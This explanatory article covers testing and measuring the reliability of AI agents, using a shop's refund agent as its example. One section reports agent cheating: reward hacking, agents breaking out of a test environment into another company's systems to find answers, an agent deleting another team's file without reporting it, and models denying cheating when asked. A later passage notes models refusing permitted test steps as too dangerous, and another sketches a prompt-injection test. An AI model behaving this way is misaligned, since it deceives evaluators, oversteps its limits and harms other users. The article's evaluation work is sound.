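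Anthropic suggests giving partial credit on longer tasks. An agent that verifies the customer and identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is closer to working than one that fails at the first step, but a single pass-or-fail result would count both as failures.

### A case the agent must refuse

An agent that refunds everyone would pass the kettle test every time, so the team also needs a matching case where the agent should refuse. The simplest way to make one is to change a single fact, such as the delivery date. If the kettle arrived on 31 March, 45 days before the customer writes, the agent should refuse the refund and explain why.

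The test has to check the explanation as well as the database. If it checked only that the database showed no refund, an agent that crashed at the start would pass.

Anthropic learned to test both kinds of case while building web search for its Claude assistant. The team wanted Claude to search when asked about the weather but answer from memory when asked who founded Apple. Testing only questions that need a search could have produced an assistant that searches for almost everything. The team wrote tests for both kinds of question and needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

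The shop can make it harder for the agent to refuse by having the customer insist, or say that a manager has already agreed. A test with only one message would miss an agent that refuses the first request but pays after the third.

The case of the customer who was in hospital doesn't yet make a good test. Anthropic's standard is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict, and two of the shop's managers might disagree about her. Before the team writes the test, the managers have to decide whether the agent should refuse her, pay her or pass her case to staff. If they decide that both paying her and passing the case on are acceptable, the grader should accept either.

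### Code, model and human graders

Code can grade the kettle test's first three criteria by comparing amounts and order numbers in the database and looking for the identity check in the trace. Such graders are fast, cheap to run, and return the same result every time, but they reject correct answers that come in a form the programmer did not expect.

It is harder to write code that checks whether the last message explains the refund clearly. A search for the word "refund" would pass "I can't give you a refund" and fail "we've sent your $45 back". Many teams instead have another language model judge the conversation against a written criterion. This handles varied wording, but it costs more than running code, and the model's verdict can be wrong or change from run to run. Anthropic recommends grading each criterion separately and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information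 to decide.

Teams check model graders against the judgments of people who know the business. These experts are too slow and expensive to read every trial, and they do not always agree with one another.

To calibrate a model grader, the team compares its verdicts with those of people who graded the same replies. Suppose staff read 100 of the agent's final messages and judge 90 clear and 10 unclear. A model grader that calls every message clear would agree with them 90% of the time while missing all 10 unclear ones. The team therefore needs to check agreement separately for the clear and unclear messages, or use a measure that corrects for agreement by chance.

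One such measure is Cohen's kappa. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*). The grader that labels everything clear scores zero, because its 90% agreement with staff is what would be expected by chance. A grader that correctly labels eight of the 10 unclear messages and mislabels four of the 90 clear ones agrees with staff 94% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is 80.4%, so its kappa is about 0.69.

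Staff should also grade some messages independently, since a model is unlikely to agree with people more than they agree with each other. When Xiong and colleagues had two annotators categorise conditions in code, the two agreed closely (kappa 0.96). Agreement on whether a message is clear will probably be lower, because that judgement leaves more room for opinion.

The disagreements show what to change. For example, the criterion may say "clear and polite" while the grader has been failing messages that contain no apology. After rewording the criterion, the team should test the grader on new messages, because the team chose the new wording to fit the old ones. Anthropic advises calibrating model graders closely with experts but doesn't say how much agreement is enough. Descript, whose agent edits videos, moved from grading by hand to model graders and still has people check the graders periodically.

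### Tests that compare two runs

Some tests don't need an agreed answer. A programmer testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.1 to ten decimal places, but does know that sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) must be equal. If the function returns different values for the two, it has a bug. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues described this approach in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing.

In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues brought similar tests to language software in a method called CheckList. One kind of test changes a detail that should not affect the program's result. For example, replacing the name of a city in a message about an airline should not change whether the program classes the message as positive or negative. Another kind makes a change that should shift the result in only one direction, if at all. Adding an insult, for instance, should not make the program rate the message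 as more positive.

Both kinds suit the shop's agent. A customer who writes "my kettle came broken, want money back" should get the same decision as one who writes a formal letter with the same facts. Moving the delivery from 29 days ago to 31 should turn a refund into a refusal. Kohl and colleagues use the idea to test agents in several languages. They ask in English, German and Chinese for events in Munich. Each time, they check that the agent calls the event search with the right city, so the tester doesn't have to judge a reply in Chinese.

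Huo and colleagues see such relations as a useful basis for testing agents, whose exact output varies between runs. But that variation can also make these tests fail when the wording has no effect. If an agent pays in 80% of runs with either wording, a single run of each will still disagree 32% of the time. The team therefore has to run each wording several times and compare how often the agent pays.

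A relation test also can't detect a mistake that the agent makes consistently. An agent that refuses every customer treats all wordings alike, so the shop still needs tests with known answers.

### Capability suites and regression suites

A team can use its test tasks to find out whether the agent is improving and whether a change has broken anything. Anthropic recommends a separate suite of tasks for each purpose.

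A capability suite contains tasks the agent cannot yet do reliably, such as handling an order of six items in which two are damaged and one came from another seller. Its pass rate should start low, leaving room for progress. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already does well, such as the $45 kettle case. The agent should pass these nearly every time, so a drop in the pass rate probably means that something has broken.

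A combined score can hide such a drop. Suppose the shop's agent passes all 80 regression tasks and six of the 20 capability tasks. After a change, it passes 75 of the regression tasks and 12 of the capability tasks. The total has risen from 86 to 87, although the agent now fails five regression tasks it used to pass.

Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression suite. A capability suite that has become too easy no longer shows whether the agent is improving. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short tests did not capture the model's gains on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built harder tests.

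Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, so a team doesn't need hundreds to begin. It recommends basing the first ones on what the developers already check by hand and what users have complained about.

### Faulty tests

An agent can score poorly because of faults in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After fixes to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the test and the harness both changed, it is unclear how much of the increase came from fixing the test.

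A faulty test can also rank models in the wrong order. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told agents in some tasks to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction, including Claude, scored lower than models that ignored it.

The tau-bench airline tasks had more widespread problems. Princeton left 24 of them out of its reliability study. It reported that some of their answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required an action that the airline's written policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that the customer had no right to cancel, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules it had been given.

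An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and failed the 24 faulty ones would score 52% on the full set. The highest accuracy in Princeton's results for the full set is 58.8%, so the top-scoring agent must have passed some faulty tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether it did those tasks well or matched a wrong answer key. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark's maintainers published corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated.

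Scores can also be too high. *TAU-bench Airline* reports that Princeton researchers withdrew one agent's airline results in December 2025 because the worked examples given to the agent included tasks from the test.

Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking test by using a loophole to find a better solution, and this case is harder to classify. An airline might welcome the solution, or it might want its agent to avoid such loopholes. Someone has to decide which before correcting the test, and may choose to change the policy instead.

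Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has checked the details of the test and read some of the traces. If the strongest models fail a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic treats that as a sign that the task is probably broken.

### Agents that cheat

An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. If the shop's grader checked only whether the support ticket was marked "resolved", an agent could change the ticket's status and pay nothing. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a check but defeats its purpose.

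An agent can pass a test by finding the answer somewhere the tester did not intend. The US standards agency NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that it would not have in a realistic setting. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

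In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. The test counts tampering with the grader, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it as cheating. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

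The table gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
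| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With differences this large, the same pass rate can mean different things for different models. But the figures are averages over Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they don't predict how often an agent would cheat in a shop. A rate of 4% could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or from one that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25.

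Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. NIST used software to search traces for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported, but warns that it may have missed others.

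Another approach is to plant a shortcut that leaves evidence when an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such shortcuts to Terminal-Bench tasks so that code can detect their use, without a person or a model having to recognise cheating. The shop could do the same by giving the agent a tool that marks tickets as resolved, and recording every ticket that the agent closes without a refund or a valid reason for refusing one. This method only detects agents that take the planted shortcut, so the grader still has to check the refund itself.

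### What open-source projects test

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for tests in 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars each. Of these projects, 87.3% had conventional software tests, and 60.5% had tests related to security or safety, such as a check that the agent cannot open a forbidden website. Only 49.7% had some way to evaluate the agent's behaviour, such as a benchmark or attempts to provoke it into misbehaving.

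Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests specifically for prompt injection and similar attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will follow them. Among the projects for which Dai and colleagues considered such tests most relevant, 97.8% had none.

These figures show whether a project contains a given kind of test, not how good the tests are. A project with a single evaluation script counts towards the 49.7%. The researchers could see only what developers had published by May 2026, so the study may have missed companies' private tests. Agents that are not open source may also be tested differently.

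The missing tests can be easy to write. The shop could take its kettle test and add a line to the order's delivery note telling the agent to refund every order on the account. The expected result is still one refund of $45 and no other change in the database.

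## How many test runs does a reliability claim need?

The kettle test runs the agent five times. An agent that handles the kettle correctly only 55% of the time will pass all five trials about one time in 20, so five passes are weak evidence of reliability.

The number of runs a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure and a statement of the operating conditions, as well as evidence. "The agent is 99% reliable" doesn't define failure or state the conditions. A team can work out how many runs would support a claim that includes both, such as "The agent refunds the wrong amount in fewer than 1% of ordinary customer requests."

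### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When an agent repeats the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while its chance of succeeding in all three is 0.75³, or about 42%.

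A programmer who asks for three versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the tests cares about pass@3. The shop can't choose the best of three refunds after issuing them. If three customers write about cracked kettles, all three should get their money back, so pass^3 is the better measure for the shop.

An average pass rate doesn't determine either measure. Both of these agents average 75%:

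| Agent | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 75% of the time | 98% | 42% |
| Always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest | 75% | 75% |

If a failed task is run again, the first agent will usually solve it, but the second will fail again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two patterns by counting the tasks an agent always, sometimes and never solves.

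*τ-Bench* introduced pass^k in 2024. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

To estimate pass^3 from five trials, *τ-Bench* calculates the share of three-trial groups that contain only successes. If four of the five trials succeed, four of the ten possible groups qualify, so the estimate is 40%. In general, the estimate of pass^*k* from *n* trials with *c* successes is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. Calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives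 an estimate that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed.

Multiplying success rates also requires independent trials, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often aren't independent. For example, if the payment system is down for ten minutes, every trial during that time fails.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

Suppose the shop's agent passes 45 of 50 different tasks, with one trial each. The standard error, which measures how much the pass rate would typically vary from one random set of tasks to another, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a pass rate *p* of 0.9 and *n* = 50 tasks, it is 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 82% to 98%.

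This simple interval is inaccurate for small samples with pass rates near 100%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a corrected version, the Wilson interval, which gives a range of about 79% to 96% here. It also proposes three possible results for an agent test: pass, fail and inconclusive. If the shop requires a pass rate of at least 85%, then 45 passes in 50 runs and 90 in 100 are both inconclusive, because 85% falls inside each interval. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

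These formulas assume that the result on each task is independent of the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined MGSM, a benchmark that poses the same mathematics questions in many languages. When he accounted for the similarity of results across translations of the same question, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Similarly, ten rewordings of each of five complaints may provide little more evidence than five tasks.

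### Detecting that a new version is worse

A team that changes its system prompt wants to know whether the agent has got worse. The usual design accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and a 20% risk of missing a real one (this is called 80% power). If the pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

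The difference is squared in the denominator, so small changes need very large samples:

| Pass rate falls from 90% to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 87% | about 1,770 |
| 89% | about 14,750 |

If an agent runs 50,000 times a day, a fall in its success rate from 90% to 87% means 1,500 more failures a day, and a suite of 50 tasks would usually miss the drop.

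A single pass through a suite can rank two agents in the wrong order. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran one agent three times on the same cases, in which it had to find the cause of a software failure. It scored 62%, 69% and 76%. A rival agent scored between 66% and 71%, so either could have scored higher in a single pass. The results varied much less with a stronger model.

A team can reduce the number of runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose that on 5% of all tasks the old version passes and the new one fails, and on 2% the old version fails and the new one passes. The pass rate still falls by three points, but the result changes on only 7% of the tasks. The variance of the difference per task is 0.07 − 0.03², or about 0.069, compared with 0.203 for independent samples, so the team needs about 600 tasks instead of 1,770.

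The saving depends on the two versions tending to fail the same tasks. If their failures were unrelated, about 20% of results would change, and pairing would save nothing. Miller expects a positive correlation even between unrelated models and recommends the paired comparison wherever it is feasible. His own example, which uses different assumptions about how scores vary, requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

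Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks can work early in development, when a change often has a large effect. If a better description of the refund tool raises the pass rate from 50% to 80%, about 36 runs per version are enough to detect the improvement. The same suite becomes too small once the agent works well and each remaining change raises the pass rate by only two or three percentage points.

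### Why more trials do not replace more tasks

It is easier to run 50 existing tasks 20 times than to write 950 new ones. Whether this helps depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of one task. With *M* tasks and *N* trials of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

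(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *N*) / *M*

More trials shrink only the second term. The two agents that average 75% are the extreme cases. With one trial of each of 50 tasks, both have a standard error of 6.1 points. With 20 trials of each task, the first agent's standard error falls to 1.4 points, because all its variation is between runs. The second agent's stays at 6.1 points, because the 19 extra trials of each task repeat the first result and so don't reduce the uncertainty about how the agent would do on a new task.

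Most agents fall between these extremes. In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark has 198 questions. Collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By his formula, even unlimited answers would only reduce it to about 6.6 points.

Repeated trials are the right choice if the team wants to know only about those 50 tasks. This is partly true of a regression suite, since the shop wants the agent to handle the cracked kettle case correctly, whatever that case shows about other tasks.

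Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. A true-or-false question that the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one it would get right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. Miller calculates that if difficulty is spread evenly, the variance between questions triples. That increase cancels everything gained by removing the randomness in the answers. The team would also be testing the model with different settings from those its customers use.

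### What a clean record shows

A team hopes to see no serious failures, such as refunding the wrong customer. When it sees none, the standard error is useless because the formula gives zero.

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Taking logs of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

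After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 500 failures a day for an agent that runs 50,000 times a day. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, the team needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 47,000 runs in total to make the same claim. If the team changes the agent to fix the failure, it has a new version and has to start counting again.

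The cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 30,000 runs would cost $150,000 to $450,000. The short runs in his own experiments averaged about three cents each, so 30,000 of those would cost about $900.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose one customer in 20 writes in Portuguese and every test is in English. The agent could fail all of these customers, 2,500 a day, and still pass every test. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

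### The limits of testing for very high reliability

In 1993, two papers applied this arithmetic to software that lives depend on. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, covers systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

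Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their small failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that multiplying the rates assumes the programs fail independently, and that confirming this at such low rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, shows that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing, if there is no other evidence about it. The same holds for an agent. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that *n* clean runs will be followed by another *n* is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). After 300 clean test runs, the shop would have roughly an even chance of getting through its next 300 customers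 without a failure, which is less than nine minutes of use at 50,000 runs a day.

A shop doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, and it can run thousands of tests in parallel. It can feasibly test for a failure rate of one in 10,000, but not one in a billion. The $100 limit in the harness also reduces how much the shop has to prove. It needs to show that the limit works, rather than prove statistically that the model will never try to refund $5,000.

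### Stopping a test early

If an agent fails its first ten runs, there is little point in running it another 90 times. But if a team keeps checking an ordinary statistical test and stops when the result looks good, five evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of queries is fixed in advance, and uses intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops.

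Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%. It keeps a running score, starting at zero. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.69, so one failure cancels out nearly six passes. If the team accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a 90% agent and a 10% risk of accepting an 80% agent, it accepts the agent when the score reaches −2.25 and rejects it at +2.89. It would therefore accept an agent that passes its first 20 runs.

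The test takes about 54 runs on average by Wald's formulas, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the agent at 80%, but that doesn't follow from his formula. A test of fixed size needs about 100 runs. The reduction in runs applies only to the difference the team chose beforehand. An agent that has dropped to 87% would still pass this test about three times out of four.

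In Bhardwaj's experiments, with four models and three kinds of work, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. But every agent passed every run, and he did not introduce any faults that would lower the pass rate. The experiments therefore show how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails, but they don't measure how well it detects one that has got worse. He also compared traces by features such as tool use and length, and reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. Because the experiments included no known regression, they can't show how many of these detections were false alarms.

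Sequential tests assume that runs are independent and conditions stay constant. Bhardwaj notes that a provider may break these assumptions by reusing stored answers to identical requests or by updating the model partway through testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that tasks should run in random order, because a test that starts with the easiest tasks could stop too soon. The result also applies only to the scenario tested, even after 22 runs without a failure.

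### Running part of the suite

Meta has an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. At that speed, 30,000 single-question runs would take about a week. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested how well part of this benchmark could predict the score on the whole. The study used 574 past runs of the benchmark from 52 days of development, the first 287 to learn about the questions and the other 287 to check the predictions.

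They tried using a fixed subset of the questions. They estimated each question's difficulty with a model from educational testing, in which a version of the agent with ability *θ* passes a question of difficulty *β* with probability 1/(1 + exp(*β* − *θ*)). They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. Another method, adaptive testing, chooses each question based on the answers so far. In its simplest form, it picks the question whose result is hardest to predict, because a question the agent is almost certain to pass adds little information.

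With 200 questions, the score from a random selection differed from the full benchmark score by 1.79 points on average. The error was 1.40 points for the fixed subset and 1.03 for the best adaptive method, which models the agent as having several abilities instead of one. Reusing old results for questions with stable answers worked less well, with an average error of 1.54 points even when 69% of the benchmark was run.

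Meta nevertheless adopted the fixed subsets. They are simpler to operate, all the questions can run at the same time, and developers can compare versions question by question. A subset chosen with data from one agent also worked for five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points at 200 questions.

These errors are differences from the full benchmark score, which is an estimate of how the agent does on new questions. At a pass rate of 90%, a score from 519 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points. She and Lin did not measure how often a subset would miss a regression. A fault that affects only some of the 319 omitted questions would leave the subset's score unchanged, which is a good reason for their advice to run the full benchmark periodically.

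### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

All of these methods need failures to occur in testing, or enough clean runs to rule them out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They measured this chance for each query and studied how the highest values rise with the number of queries.

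In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. If *p* is the riskiest query's chance of producing a harmful answer, the method assumes that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, it falls to 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 2.0 for 100,000, so *p* rises to about 5% and then 13%. In practice, the researchers fit a trend line to the ten highest values in the test.

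Most of their tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, it was that close 72% of the time, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A tenfold error is large, but 900 runs without a failure could, alone, only have shown that the failure rate was probably below one in 300.

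The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. They can differ because people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. Each line is also fitted to only ten values, so the forecast can change depending on which queries are in the test.

For the shop's agent, measuring the chances would take the most computation. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's token probabilities, without generating any text. But a wrong refund comes at the end of several tool calls and messages, so the team would have to run each conversation many times. When the researchers estimated the chances by repeated sampling, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all. They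 suggest reducing this work by abandoning queries that soon look harmless. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate.

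## What do traces show that test scores do not?

If the shop's agent passes 90% of its tests, the team knows how often it fails but not why. One bad tool could cause every failure, or each failure could have a different cause. Someone has to read the traces to find out.

### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose that on 15 May 2026 a customer asks for her money back for a dented toaster, and the agent pays her $60. Leaving out the identity check, the trace might contain these three steps:

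| Step | New in the model's input | Model's output | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for a refund: dented toaster, order 5120 | Call to look up order 5120 | One toaster, $60, delivered 04/05/2026 |
| 2 | The lookup result | Reasoning: delivered 4 May, 11 days ago, within the limit. Call to refund $60 | Refund accepted |
| 3 | The payment confirmation | Message that $60 is on its way | None |

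The refund was a mistake because the toaster had arrived 40 days earlier, on 5 April. The delivery company writes the month first, but the model read 04/05 as 4 May. The first error was the ambiguous date in step 1, so the team should change the lookup tool to spell out the month.

The same refund could have had other causes. The tool might have returned "5 April 2026", and the model might have paid because it misread the policy and thought the 30-day limit didn't cover damaged goods. The team could then reword the system prompt or enforce the limit in the harness. Or the toaster might have been a replacement for one that broke, and the policy might not say which delivery starts the 30 days. In that case the managers would have to agree on a rule before anyone could write it down. A test that checks the database would record the same failure in all three cases.

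This run raised no errors. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, classifies about 75% of failures as silent, meaning that people found them only by inspecting the output.

To find the cause, a reader needs the model's inputs as well as its outputs. If the trace held only outputs, the agent would seem to have invented the date of 4 May. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) record the complete input and output of every step, the raw log of each tool call, and the system's prompts, tools and code. They also examined 184 failed runs from an earlier collection that kept only the agents' outputs, and concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of them.

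Complete traces also contain names, addresses and, for the customer who was in hospital, medical details. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations, includes filtering out personal information as part of preparing traces for analysis. But filtering can also remove the record of what caused a failure. If the team deletes the mention of the hospital stay, nobody can tell from the trace why the agent accepted a late claim.

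### Error analysis

Developers call the systematic reading of traces error analysis. The team takes a sample of traces and, for each failed run, writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong. Later errors often follow from the first, as the refund followed from the date. The team then groups similar notes and counts them. With 100 failed runs, the shop might get this result:

| First failure | Runs | Consequence |
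|---|---|---|
| Asks for an order number the customer has already given | 41 | Annoyed customers |
| Passes a routine case to staff | 29 | Wasted staff time |
| Misreads a delivery date | 27 | Wrong refunds and refusals |
| Refunds another customer's order | 3 | Lost money and a privacy breach |

The team might fix the last problem first because it does the most harm, even though it is the rarest. It would then turn a few traces from each group into test tasks to catch any later change that brings one of these failures back.

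A random sample shows how common each failure is, but it can miss some of the most informative runs. Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at runs that came close to a step limit, tasks with different results on repeated attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. They recommend sampling rare but critical situations more heavily. The team should count traces chosen in these ways separately, because including them would distort the estimates of how common each failure is.

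Practitioners often advise starting error analysis with at least 100 traces. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a failure that affects 1% of runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nobody has measured whether 100 is the right number, and that no controlled experiment shows that error analysis improves agents. It still recommends error analysis because the procedure leaves a record of how a team got from its traces to its categories.

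### Why ready-made categories miss failures

A team could save time by starting from a published list of failures. One of the best known is MAST, which *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced for systems in which several agents work together. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The 14 kinds include repeating a step and losing the conversation history.

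The people who developed MAST at first disagreed about how to apply it. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which bases the list on a close reading of 150 traces, reports a kappa of only 0.24 in the first round and 0.88 after they had refined the definitions. Readers who took no part in refining them might agree less.

Failure categories developed on one kind of system may not suit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep information private from each other. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST, while three of MAST's categories, including lost conversation history, don't arise because each agent keeps its own context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a project whose early list of failures left out the ones that dominated its own traces, although public lists covered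 related ones. The project developed the third version of its list by labelling its traces.

Searching traces for particular words has a similar weakness. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, models scored unexpectedly low on a cybersecurity test, and a person reading the traces found that some had declined key steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few such cases, because the models refused in many other ways.

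In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated grounded theory to develop categories from traces. Grounded theory is a social-science method in which researchers develop categories from their material and stop when new material adds no new ones. In the automated version, one agent labels what happens in each trace and quotes the evidence, a second groups the labels, and a third merges the groups into a running list. The process stops after consecutive rounds add almost no new categories.

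On three benchmarks, the resulting lists covered between 74% and 91% of the failure types that human experts had identified. They also included some that the experts had missed, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. The experts' categories separated planning from action, so this failure fitted neither. The lists were less reliable for individual runs, covering the expert's explanation for only 58% of traces on GAIA. All these figures depend on a language model's classification of what counted as covered.

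### Standards that shift during grading

People also change their minds about what counts as a failure as they read more outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Two participants first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike". One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

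Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers but could work out those criteria only by grading. The sessions were short and the group was small, but the researchers doubted that more time would settle the criteria, because new outputs kept raising new questions. A team that changes a criterion halfway through should therefore regrade the earlier traces.

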